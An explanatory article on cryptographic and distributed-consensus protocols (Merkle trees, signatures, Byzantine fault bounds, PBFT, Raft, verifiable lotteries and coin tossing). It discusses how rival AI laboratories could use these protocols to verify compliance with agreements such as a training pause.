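# Leader election, attestation and ledgers: what cryptographic protocols can guarantee, and their use in overseeing AI

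## What are these protocols made of?

A cryptographic protocol is a fixed sequence of messages and calculations that lets two or more parties reach a result each can rely on, even if some of the others cheat. The most familiar protocols keep messages secret. Others let a group of computers agree on a shared record (a ledger), pick one member to act for the rest (leader election), or check what software a distant machine is running (remote attestation). Most of the theory is older than today's AI industry. Surveys of ways to verify claims about AI date back to at least 2020, judging by the earlier work listed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

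Suppose two rival AI laboratories promise each other not to run a certain kind of training, such as recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor. Neither laboratory will let the other's engineers into its data centre, because a visit that exposed a forbidden run would also expose model designs, training data and customers' files. How could each check whether the other had kept its promise?

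The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a meaningful pause would require each leading laboratory to be able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic also expects that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to a statement in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. For now, the approach relies on human evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan for outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops inside each laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that his company has begun working with such evaluators, though he considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.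 Evaluators can work only where a company lets them in, and its rivals then have to trust what the evaluators report.

A protocol could help the two laboratories in five ways. It could provide secrecy, so that neither side can read the other's models and data. It could provide integrity, so that the usage log a laboratory hands over in March is still the same in June. If several auditors keep copies of the log, they need agreement on a single version. When an auditor draws ten jobs at random for inspection, the draw should be fair, meaning that neither laboratory can influence it. Finally, somebody has to prove what the chips ran, because a log that nobody has altered may still have been false when it was written.

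Encryption provides only secrecy, by scrambling a file so that nobody without the key can read it. The laboratory that writes the log holds the key, so it can encrypt a false log as easily as a true one, or send different versions to different auditors. Encryption alone does not even stop outsiders from tampering. A stream cipher combines a file, bit by bit, with a secret random-looking sequence, so flipping one bit of the scrambled file flips the same bit of the original. In standard text encoding, the characters 0 and 1 differ by a single bit, so an outsider who knows where a number appears in the file can change 10,000 to 11,000 without the key. Modern systems add a check value that reveals such changes, but anyone who holds the key, including the laboratory, can compute a valid check value for a false log.

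### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any practical size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is one word or a whole training set. A hash function is secure under NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification, if nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages that share one. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are far more possible files than digests.

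*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) gives the example of one person handing another a slip of paper with the SHA-256 hash of a large file. The second person can then fetch the file over any unreliable route and hash what arrives. If the two hashes match, the file is intact.

The slip also binds the person who wrote it, who cannot later pass off a different file as the promised one. A hash used this way is called a commitment, a short published value that fixes some data before anyone else sees it. However, a bare hash may not hide the data well. If a laboratory commits to the answer to a yes-or-no question by publishing the hash of "yes" or "no", a rival can hash both words and see which one matches. The laboratory can prevent this by hashing the answer together with a long random number. To open the commitment later, it reveals both the answer and the number, and anyone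 can check them against the hash.

All of this depends on the hash function staying secure, and hash functions weaken over time. Cox notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that by 2017 researchers could produce collisions for it.

### Merkle trees

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company keep a database of all its workloads and the GPU-hours each one used (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). One line in its example records a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, along with the user, the model and the training data. An auditor might want to check one line in a log of a million against a commitment the company made a month earlier. If that commitment is a single hash of the whole file, the auditor needs the whole file to recompute it. At 200 bytes a line, the file would be 200 megabytes, and the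 auditor would see all the other lines too.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The laboratory hashes each record separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and carries on upward until one hash remains, the root. Only the root goes to the auditor in advance. For eight records the tree looks like this, with numbers showing which records each hash covers:

```
                 root
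              /        \
         1-4              5-8*
        /    \           /    \
    1-2*     3-4      5-6      7-8
    /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
   1    2   3    4*  5    6   7    8
```

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the laboratory sends the record and the three starred hashes. The auditor hashes record 3, joins the result to the hash of record 4 and hashes the pair, which gives the 3-4 hash. Combining that with the 1-2 hash in the same way gives the 1-4 hash, and combining the 1-4 hash with the 5-8 hash gives the root. If this root matches the one the laboratory published last month, record 3 was in the log.

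A proof for a log of eight records takes three hashes because 8 is 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, a 20-hash proof is 640 bytes long, and the auditor runs the hash function 21 times to check it. A billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The laboratory cannot slip in a false record, because it would have to supply neighbouring hashes that lead from that record to the same root. Somewhere on the way up, two different inputs would then have to give the same hash, and nobody can find such a collision. The hashing must also distinguish records from pairs of hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of the certificates that vouch for websites' encryption keys. It requires one marker byte in front of every record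 before hashing and a different byte in front of every pair of hashes. Without these markers, a cheat could join two hashes from inside the tree and present them as a record.

The proof leaks a little information because it includes the hash of the neighbouring record, and an auditor who can guess that record can use the hash to confirm the guess. A confidential log therefore needs a random number in every record. A much larger gap is that the tree covers only what the laboratory chose to log. An auditor can use the proof to confirm that a record is in the log, but not to detect a training run that nobody logged.

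### Signatures, single and shared

A digital signature ties a root to its owner. The laboratory generates two linked numbers, a private key that it guards and a public key that it publishes. It uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but the public key does not let them forge another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of software updates, which a company signs so that a computer with its public key can tell real updates from counterfeits. If a laboratory signs its log's root every night, it cannot later disown one except by claiming that somebody stole its key. The signature shows that the private key was used to sign those exact bytes, but not that the log is true.

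With a threshold signature, several parties share that power. Five auditors might hold shares of one private key, so that any three can sign together but any two cannot. A simpler example shows how to share the secret number 7 among three auditors so that any two can recover it. We draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give the auditors its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16 respectively. Any two auditors can redraw the line from their points and find its height at x = 0, which is 7. One auditor alone knows only one point, and lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. Requiring three auditors instead of two takes a parabola instead of a line. Working schemes use a form of clock arithmetic, and each auditor computes a partial signature from a share, so the full key need never exist in one place. Outsiders see one ordinary signature and check it against one public key.

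When a signature requires three of five auditors, two corrupt auditors cannot forge one, but three who refuse to take part can block every signature. Raising the threshold to four makes forgery harder but lets any two auditors block signing by not taking part.

A simpler arrangement is to collect a separate signature from each party. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), combines this with the Merkle tree. The authority that issues a website's certificate enters it in a log and signs the state of the log, and other parties who have checked the log add their own signatures. The certificate consists of those signatures and a Merkle proof for that one entry.

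### Proving without showing

A Merkle proof still reveals the record it concerns. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the prover has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and the verifier is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. The verifier takes both balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, but the verifier still doesn't know which ball is red.

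Mathematical versions replace the balls with statements about committed data. A laboratory could in principle commit to its workload log and then prove, without revealing any line of it, that research on new capabilities took no more than 20 percent of the listed GPU-hours. That is the share in Dean and Larsen's picture of a company that has slowed down. Some schemes, called ZK-SNARKs, compress such a proof into one short message that needs no back-and-forth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites three papers from 2024 that apply them to AI workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any protocol that hides everything except whether a claim is true, even without a strict mathematical proof. Under either definition, a laboratory that commits to invented numbers can still prove true statements about them.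 Linking the numbers to real chips takes other means, such as signed reports from the hardware.

### Failures, delays and two kinds of promise

When there is more than one verifier, a laboratory can equivocate, which means sending conflicting statements to different parties. It can sign one root for an auditor in London and a different root for an auditor in Geneva, and every Merkle proof will check out for both. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can get around their auditing method by showing inconsistent views to different users, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. But if the two auditors compare their signed roots, they can prove that the laboratory equivocated.

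Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, classifies failures by how severe they can be. In a crash fault, a participant stops and sends nothing more. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including telling different people different things. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), who imagined generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. They reduced the problem to a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and set two conditions. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If the commander is a traitor, any common order will do, so a group can meet both conditions while agreeing on something false. A Byzantine fault doesn't require malice, since a broken component that sends garbled readings behaves the same way. Engineers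 generally assumed that a system of three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that a Byzantine fault can defeat any three-computer scheme of the traditional kind.

What a protocol can guarantee depends on the network as well as the participants. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) defines a synchronous system as one with known upper limits on how long a message takes and how far the computers' speeds can differ. If every reply must arrive within two seconds, silence after two seconds proves that something has failed. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so nobody can tell whether a silent auditor has crashed or is just slow. This ambiguity can make agreement impossible to guarantee: *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed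 Consensus*, by Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, recounts an earlier proof that in a fully asynchronous system, no protocol without random choices can withstand even one failure. The internet falls between the two cases, so the 1988 paper introduced partial synchrony, in which, for example, limits on delay exist but nobody knows them in advance.

Under these conditions, a protocol can provide two guarantees, safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, in this case that no two honest auditors certify different roots for the same night. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, in this case that every night's root gets its certificate. Either is easy to achieve alone, since auditors who never sign anything are safe and auditors who sign whatever arrives never get stuck. The hard part is achieving both, and many designs give up liveness before safety when the network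 is unreliable. DISC (2007), a distributed-computing conference, credits the partial synchrony paper with helping people understand that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress during stable periods.

The difference between safety and liveness matters in practice to two laboratories that distrust each other. Two conflicting signed certificates are lasting proof that somebody broke safety. A liveness failure never produces such proof, because liveness only requires an answer "eventually", and a laboratory that keeps blaming its network for late answers has not yet violated that requirement. An agreement that relied on such a protocol would therefore need deadlines. Missing a deadline is a definite event, so it counts as a breach of safety, but deadlines are fair only on a network whose delays have a known limit.

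A reader therefore learns very little about a protocol from the word "secure". A Merkle proof guarantees that a record was in the log behind a given root. This holds however the log keeper cheats, provided that nobody can find hash collisions and the auditor has the right root. But the proof doesn't protect against a log keeper who leaves records out. For each protocol, we need to ask what it guarantees, against whom, and on what assumptions.

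## How many dishonest members can a group tolerate?

When several auditors keep copies of one log, they have to agree on a single version even if some of them lie. The number of liars a group can tolerate depends on the problem and the network, so textbooks variously give the limit as "fewer than a third", "fewer than half" or "any number".

### Three generals and one traitor

In the generals' problem, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, begins with unsigned, or "oral", messages. Every message sent arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message was not sent. But when a lieutenant passes on what the commander told him, the others have no proof that he is repeating it accurately.

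Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he sent different orders and both lieutenants are loyal. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore always make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

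Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often wrong, and rely on the rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues, who showed that a group can tolerate f traitors if and only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. The limit for larger groups follows from the three-general case. Suppose six generals could tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then each play two of the six parts, and one traitor among them would control only two parts. The three would therefore be able to tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues prove the same bound for approximate agreement, where the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

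Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each obeys the majority of his three reports, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders truthfully, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result.

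This takes nine messages. The same method, repeated in layers, needs 156 messages for seven generals with two traitors and 3,609 for ten generals with three. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, noted that the number of messages grew exponentially in all earlier algorithms, and gave new ones that avoid this growth.

### What signatures change

If the commander signs his orders, lieutenants who receive conflicting orders can compare them, recognize that he is the traitor, and follow a default they chose in advance. Three generals can then reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor.

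Signatures alone are not enough, however, because a traitor can also exploit the timing of messages. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes a protocol with two rounds, one for the order and one for passing it on. A treacherous commander sends nothing in the first round. In the second, he sends a signed order to only one lieutenant, who has no time left to pass it on. That lieutenant obeys the order while the others fall back on the default.

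The remedy is to require one more signature each round. In round k, a lieutenant accepts an order only if k different generals have signed it, including the commander. If there are at most f traitors, the protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. An order accepted in the last round has f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is loyal and has already sent the order to everybody.

This works for any number of traitors. In a group of 100 with 98 traitors, the two loyal generals would act alike after 99 rounds. Dolev and Strong proved that no protocol that tolerates f traitors can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever kind of messages it uses.

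The result covers only broadcast, in which one known sender sends a value to the rest. In the problem usually called Byzantine agreement, every member starts with its own value, and if all the honest members start with the same value, the group must choose it. Suppose two of four auditors report 1,000 chips in a building and the other two report 1,200. If either pair may be lying, nobody can tell which number the group should adopt. Honest members must therefore be a majority, and *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* gives protocols that meet this limit by tolerating f faulty members out of 2f + 1.

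A dishonest majority also makes the record unreliable for anyone who reads it later. Decentralized Thoughts points out that a member must reject an order that arrives too late for its number of signatures, but cannot prove the arrival time to somebody who was offline. An inspector who opens the records a year later likewise cannot verify when an order arrived.

### When messages have no deadline

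All of these protocols run in rounds, so they need a known limit on how long a message can take. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows that without such a limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, even if nobody lies, every message eventually arrives intact, and at most one member crashes. This holds even when the members only have to choose between 0 and 1 and only one of them has to decide.

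The first step of the proof is to show that some starting position leaves both results possible. If some sets of starting votes lead to 0 and others lead to 1, then changing one set into the other a vote at a time must at some point flip the result. The positions just before and after that change differ only in one member's vote. If that member crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell the two positions apart, so they could reach the same result from both. At least one of the two positions must therefore leave the result open.

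Fischer and colleagues then show that unlucky delays can keep the result undecided forever. Some order of events always delivers the longest-waiting message while leaving both results possible. Otherwise, the result would depend on the order of two events at a single member. That is impossible, because the rest of the group must be able to decide without hearing from that member, in case it has crashed. Repeatedly delivering the longest-waiting message in this way gets every message delivered without any member ever deciding.

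The theorem rules out a guarantee that a group will finish, but it doesn't imply that groups will reach conflicting results or usually get stuck. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may still be solvable in practice, with more realistic assumptions about timing or with protocols that finish with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always finishes if a majority of members are working at the start and none crash after that.

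Dwork and colleagues relied on an assumption about timing. In one version of their partially synchronous network, messages may be late or lost until some unknown moment, after which a known limit on delay holds. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, and they finish once that limit holds. In this setting, signatures no longer raise the number of dishonest members a group can tolerate, and it needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones even with signatures. If members can crash but never lie, 2f + 1 are enough.

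### Four auditors and overlapping quorums

A group again needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones, but for a different reason than when the generals' messages were unsigned. Suppose four auditors certify the root of a laboratory's log every night, and one of them may be dishonest. They cannot require all four signatures, because the dishonest auditor might never sign, so they set a quorum of three signatures for a certificate.

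Suppose London, Geneva and Nairobi sign root A. A certificate for a different root B would also need three of the four auditors, so at least two of those who signed A would have to sign B as well. At most one of them is dishonest, and an honest auditor signs only one root a night, so root B can never get a certificate.

Three auditors could not do this. They would need a quorum of two to keep working when one member is silent. A dishonest Geneva could then sign root A with London and root B with Nairobi. Anyone who compared the two certificates would see that Geneva had signed both, but on a slow network London and Nairobi might already have acted by then.

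In general, a group of n members with f liars has to proceed once it has n − f signatures. Any two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members. To be sure that at least one of these is honest, the group needs n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. The smallest groups that can tolerate one, two and three liars have four, seven and ten members, with quorums of three, five and seven.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a working system, PBFT, on this arithmetic. One member acts as leader and proposes the next entry in the log. The others tell everyone which proposal they received. When a member sees that a quorum, counting the leader, has the same proposal, it announces that it is ready to commit. The entry is final once a quorum has announced this. The second vote protects the entry if the leader changes, because any quorum that a new leader consults will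 include at least one honest member that has a record of the proposal.

If the leader stalls past a time limit, the members move on to the next leader in a fixed order. PBFT uses time limits only for this purpose, so late messages can delay the log but cannot split it. Some earlier systems also relied on time limits for safety, so an attacker could slow down honest members until the group expelled them as faulty. PBFT keeps making progress as long as message delays don't keep growing faster than the time limits. Castro and Liskov used it to run a shared file system that was only 3% slower than an ordinary one with no copies.

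The calculation assumes that members fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each member different software, a different operating system, and a different administrator and password. These precautions would offer little protection if every member relied on the same AI model.

A group can also trade liveness for safety by raising its quorum. Ten members with a quorum of seven can tolerate three liars or three silent members. With a quorum of nine, they are safe against seven liars, but two silent members can stop them. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) gives the general limit on a partially synchronous network. If a protocol is safe whenever less than a share α of members is dishonest, and live whenever less than a share β is, then α + 2β cannot exceed 1. When the two shares are equal, this gives the usual limit of one third.

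| What the group wants | Network | Condition for surviving f faulty members |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast from one sender, unsigned | Known delay limit | n ≥ 3f + 1 |
| Broadcast from one sender, signed | Known delay limit | Any f, in f + 1 rounds |
| Agreement on members' own values, signed | Known delay limit | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
| Agreement or a shared log, signed or unsigned | Partially synchronous | n ≥ 3f + 1 |
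| Agreement when members only crash | Partially synchronous | n ≥ 2f + 1 |
| Guaranteed agreement without random choices | No delay limit | Impossible even for one crash |

### Who counts as a member?

All these bounds count members. If one dishonest company secretly runs three of the four auditors, the group has three dishonest members when it planned for one. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studies this problem in open networks, where a participant is only a name and a key, and anyone can make as many keys as they like. It shows that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a group cannot prevent such attacks except under unrealistic conditions.

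One defence is to make every newcomer do a large amount of computation. Douceur's example is a puzzle in which the newcomer must find numbers that, combined with a random challenge, give a hash ending in a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the work, while checking the answer takes a single hash. But a participant with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as a hundred members. If the tests are not simultaneous, even a participant with a weak computer can pass them one after another and collect identities without limit. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help either, because if five members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, five dishonest members can admit any number of invented ones.

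The simplest way to set a group's membership is to draw up a fixed list before the protocol starts. PBFT assumes such a list, which suits an agreement among a few known companies or states. The parties must still decide who may join and check that the members are independent of each other, which signatures cannot show.

Blockchains such as Bitcoin are meant to let anyone join, so they base a member's influence on resources rather than on the number of identities it has. In proof of work, members compete to solve hash puzzles, and the resource is computing power. Creating a thousand identities on one machine gains a member nothing, because they all share the same computing power. In proof of stake, the resource is the amount of the system's own currency that a member has locked up.

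*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) shows how this openness limits what protocols can guarantee. If message delays have a known limit, a protocol like Bitcoin's can reach agreement with high probability as long as dishonest members hold less than half of the computing power. On a partially synchronous network, no protocol can do so when members may come and go without notice, even if all of them are honest. A member who hears nothing cannot tell whether the others have left or their messages are late. Proof of stake can restore the one-third bound, measured in currency, but only if all the honest holders on the current list stay online.

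A fixed list of members with one vote each suits the two rival laboratories better than either kind of weighting. Proof of work would give the most influence to whoever had the most computers, and proof of stake to whoever had bought the most currency.

### Evidence after a failure

A large enough dishonest coalition can break any of these protocols, but it may have to leave evidence. Suppose two of the four auditors are dishonest, and conflicting certificates appear for roots A and B. Each certificate has three signatures, so at least two auditors signed both. Their signatures prove their guilt to anyone, even someone who trusts none of the four. In a group of 3f + 1, the same overlap identifies at least f + 1 dishonest members.

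Engineers call a protocol accountable if every breach of safety yields proof that identifies dishonest members and never implicates an honest one. Accountability also helps protocols designed to tolerate only crashes. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) points out that a single dishonest member can break Raft and Paxos, two widely used protocols of this kind, and shows how to modify them so that an audit can identify a culprit.

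Small design choices determine whether the evidence exists. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of several protocols that are equally secure in normal use. When PBFT's members sign every message, the records of one honest member are enough to convict f + 1 culprits, provided that no more than 2f members are dishonest. Another version saves time by replacing some signatures with check values that the sender and receiver compute from a shared key. The receiver could also have made these values, so they prove nothing to a third party, and no one can be convicted. Threshold signatures cause a similar problem because the combined signature doesn't show which members took part. Sheng and colleagues replace them with a form that lists the signers.

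The evidence is also weaker in groups that need only 2f + 1 members because they rely on prompt message delivery. Sheng and colleagues prove that no protocol for such groups can guarantee to expose more than one culprit, even with the records of every honest member. According to results that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden collect, accountability is impossible in the open setting where members come and go without notice.

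Even with proof of who cheated, the honest members still have to repair the log by agreeing on whom to expel and which entries to cancel. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed a procedure that does this automatically, provided that messages around the time of the attack arrive within some generous time limit. Dishonest coalitions of less than five-ninths of the members can then break safety at most once, and those of less than two-thirds at most twice.

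Withholding a vote is much harder to punish than double signing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the widely used Tendermint family of protocols, notes that a withheld vote looks exactly like one that the network lost. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) found a partial solution in *Accountable Liveness*. Whenever the log stops growing, members record whom they blame, and a majority will not blame an honest member while the network is working. If the stall lasts long enough, these records identify some of the culprits. They proved that this is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half of the time and fewer than half of the members are dishonest.

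### The case of two members

The generals' bound doesn't cover the two laboratories in a bilateral agreement. With one commander and one lieutenant, the problem is trivial because there is no second lieutenant to disagree with. The laboratories want a joint record that each of them, and perhaps an outside body, can rely on later.

If every entry needs both laboratories' signatures, the record is safe as long as one laboratory is honest, because that laboratory will never sign two conflicting versions. But either laboratory can stop the record by refusing to sign. If the two signatures also unlock a shared cluster of chips, a refusal can stop the chips too.

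No protocol can remove this choice. If the rules let either laboratory complete an entry alone when the other falls silent, a later reader cannot tell whether the other laboratory failed to answer a request or never received one. Either laboratory could therefore certify whatever it liked by claiming that the other was silent, and the two could produce conflicting records. If only one laboratory had this power, the other would have to trust it completely. An outsider who watched the messages arrive could determine who was silent, but would then be a third member of the group.

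The blame method also fails here, because it needs fewer than half of the members to be dishonest, and one out of two is exactly half. Each laboratory blames the other or the network, and no majority exists to decide between them. The agreement could instead attach a consequence to every missed deadline, whatever the cause, such as releasing the other side from its promise. But then either laboratory could trigger that consequence by staying silent.

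Adding one neutral member and requiring two signatures out of three would remove the veto. However, a dishonest member could then sign one version of the record with one member and a different version with the other. On a network like the internet, a group needs four members to tolerate one dishonest member, for example the two laboratories and two neutral auditors, with a quorum of three. Neither laboratory could block the record alone, but each would have to accept that the other three members could certify an entry over its objection.

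## How can a group pick a leader or an auditor that nobody can rig?

PBFT relies on one member to propose each entry in the log, and most practical systems for keeping a shared log have a similar leader. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) argues that a group with a series of decisions to make works faster and more simply if it first elects a leader to coordinate them. The leader can decide where each new entry goes without consulting anyone. Without a leader, four auditors could propose four different versions of the same entry and would have to settle the conflict each time.

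Choosing an auditor takes more care than choosing a leader. A dishonest PBFT leader can delay the log but can't split it into conflicting versions, because a quorum checks every proposal. If an auditor who works alone takes a bribe to pass a false record, nobody else may ever check that record.

### Elections among honest machines

*An Improved Algorithm for Decentralized Extrema-Finding in Circular Configurations of Processes* (Chang and Roberts, 1979) describes a simple election method. The machines form a circle, and each sends its own unique number to its clockwise neighbour. A machine passes on any number larger than its own and discards any smaller one. Only the largest number gets all the way round, and the machine that receives its own number back is the leader. In an earlier method by LeLann, every number travelled the whole circle, so 100 machines needed 10,000 messages. Chang and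 Roberts's method needs about 520 on average, because most numbers soon reach a machine with a larger one.

This depends on the machines having different numbers. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical machines following fixed rules cannot always elect a leader. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives a short proof for a ring. Suppose the machines start in the same state, run the same program and happen to move in step. Each one receives the same message and enters the same new state, so they stay identical, and if one declares itself leader, they all do. Random choices can break the tie. If three machines each draw a number from 1 to 1,000, the chance that any two match is about 0.3%, and they can draw again if that happens.

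Raft, the protocol that Ongaro and Ousterhout designed, divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each. The leader sends the other servers regular signals called heartbeats. A server that receives no heartbeat within a randomly chosen time starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server can vote once per term, and it votes for the first candidate to ask whose log is at least as up to date as its own. Winning takes a majority of the servers, so two candidates cannot win the same term.

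If every server stopped waiting at the same moment, each would vote for itself and none would win. Each server therefore waits for a random time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so one usually wins before the others start. Ongaro and Ousterhout first tried ranking the candidates, but kept finding new problems after each fix.

### What a dishonest member can do

In the ring, a dishonest machine can win by inventing the largest number, or prevent any result by discarding every message. In Raft, it can vote twice. Suppose A and B vote for A, C and D vote for C, and E secretly votes for both. A and C each count three votes out of five, so both become leader.

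Elections can go wrong even when nobody is trying to rig them. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2020. A faulty network switch cut one server off from its leader but not from another server. The isolated server kept calling elections and voting for itself, while the other kept voting for the old leader, which it could still reach. The cluster couldn't record anything new until the switch recovered a few minutes later. By then the stall had set off database failures that disrupted Cloudflare's customer dashboard for six and a half hours.

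Lianza and Snook later accepted that this was an omission fault, in which messages are lost but none are false. They also defend simple protocols like Raft, because a simple protocol with a rare, known weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to implement correctly.

Protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults often avoid elections. Castro and Liskov's PBFT, for example, has members lead in a fixed order, and each change of leader, called a view change, needs a quorum. Nobody can become leader by lying about votes, and if at most f members are dishonest, any f + 1 leaders in a row include an honest one. But the order is public, so an attacker can bribe the next leader's staff or knock its computers offline before its turn.

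### Private lotteries

Choosing officials by lot, or sortition, makes them harder to target in advance. Athens, Florence and Venice used it, and many courts choose juries this way. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) adapted it to a payment ledger that might have millions of users, too many for everyone to vote on every block of payments. Each user runs the lottery privately on their own computer, and only the winners announce themselves.

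The lottery uses a verifiable random function (VRF), which turns a public input and a private key into a number and a proof. Nobody without the private key can predict the number, but anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check it.

Suppose an agreement has 10,000 registered inspectors and needs a committee of about 100. The inspectors first register their public keys. A public random value, called the seed, then appears. Each inspector applies the VRF to the seed and scales the result to a number between 0 and 1. Those with a number below 0.01 are on the committee. They attach the number and its proof to their reports so anyone can check that they were selected.

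Each key must give only one valid number for each seed. An ordinary signature might not be enough, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message, so a cheat could keep signing until one won. The inspectors must also register their keys before the seed appears. Otherwise a cheat could generate new keys until one won, which would take about 100 attempts here.

Algorand gives each unit of currency the same chance of winning a seat, so creating extra identities doesn't win anyone more seats, as *Deterministic Bounds in Committee Selection* (2024) points out. Filecoin and Cardano choose block proposers in similar ways, while Ethereum uses a random seed to shuffle its validators.

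Chen and Micali designed the lottery to withstand an attacker who can corrupt any user instantly, as long as the corrupted users never hold more than a third of the money at once. Such an attacker could take over a publicly announced committee as soon as the names appeared, even if the draw was fair. In Algorand, the attacker learns who the members are only when their messages are already spreading, and each step of the voting has a new committee. According to Algorand's *Security Model*, members also delete their signing keys after each round, so an attacker who corrupts them later cannot make them sign a conflicting block.

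The lottery is fair only if nobody can manipulate its seed. If the seed came directly from the last block of payments, whoever assembled that block could try slightly different payments and publish the version with the most favourable result. Chen and Micali warn that an attacker with only a thousandth of the money could then ensure that every leader was dishonest. This would take about a thousand tries per block. Algorand prevents this by having each block's proposer compute the next seed from the old one with the VRF. The proposer then has only one valid seed to offer, but can still withhold it.

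### One secret leader

*Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) notes that Algorand's lottery is not a way to elect a single leader, because it can pick several proposers for the same block. Users can settle on the proposer with the lowest lottery number, but no proposer knows whether its number is the lowest until the others announce theirs.

Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues (2020), in *Single Secret Leader Election*, set a stricter goal: the group must choose exactly one leader, and nobody else may learn who it is until the leader comes forward with proof. Their practical method works a little like shuffling locked boxes. Each participant puts a box on a table and keeps the key. They take turns shuffling and repainting the boxes, so that nobody can follow a particular box, though each owner's key still fits. A random number then picks one box. Its owner finds that her key fits, and can later open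 the box in public to prove that she is the leader.

Backes, Berrang and colleagues explain that a leader who is both secret and unique gives attackers fewer opportunities and lets the network process more transactions. Secrecy protects an honest leader from outsiders, but it doesn't help if the draw picks a dishonest one. The practical method also relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. *Qelect* (2025) offers a replacement designed to resist quantum computers, and notes that earlier attempts lacked benchmarks showing they were practical.

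### Tossing a coin with an opponent

All of these lotteries need a random value that nobody controls. Two laboratories could try to produce one by each picking a random bit and publishing a commitment to it. Once both commitments are published, the laboratories reveal their bits. The result is heads if the bits match and tails if they differ. Neither laboratory can change its bit after seeing the other's, and the result is fair as long as at least one of them picked its bit at random.

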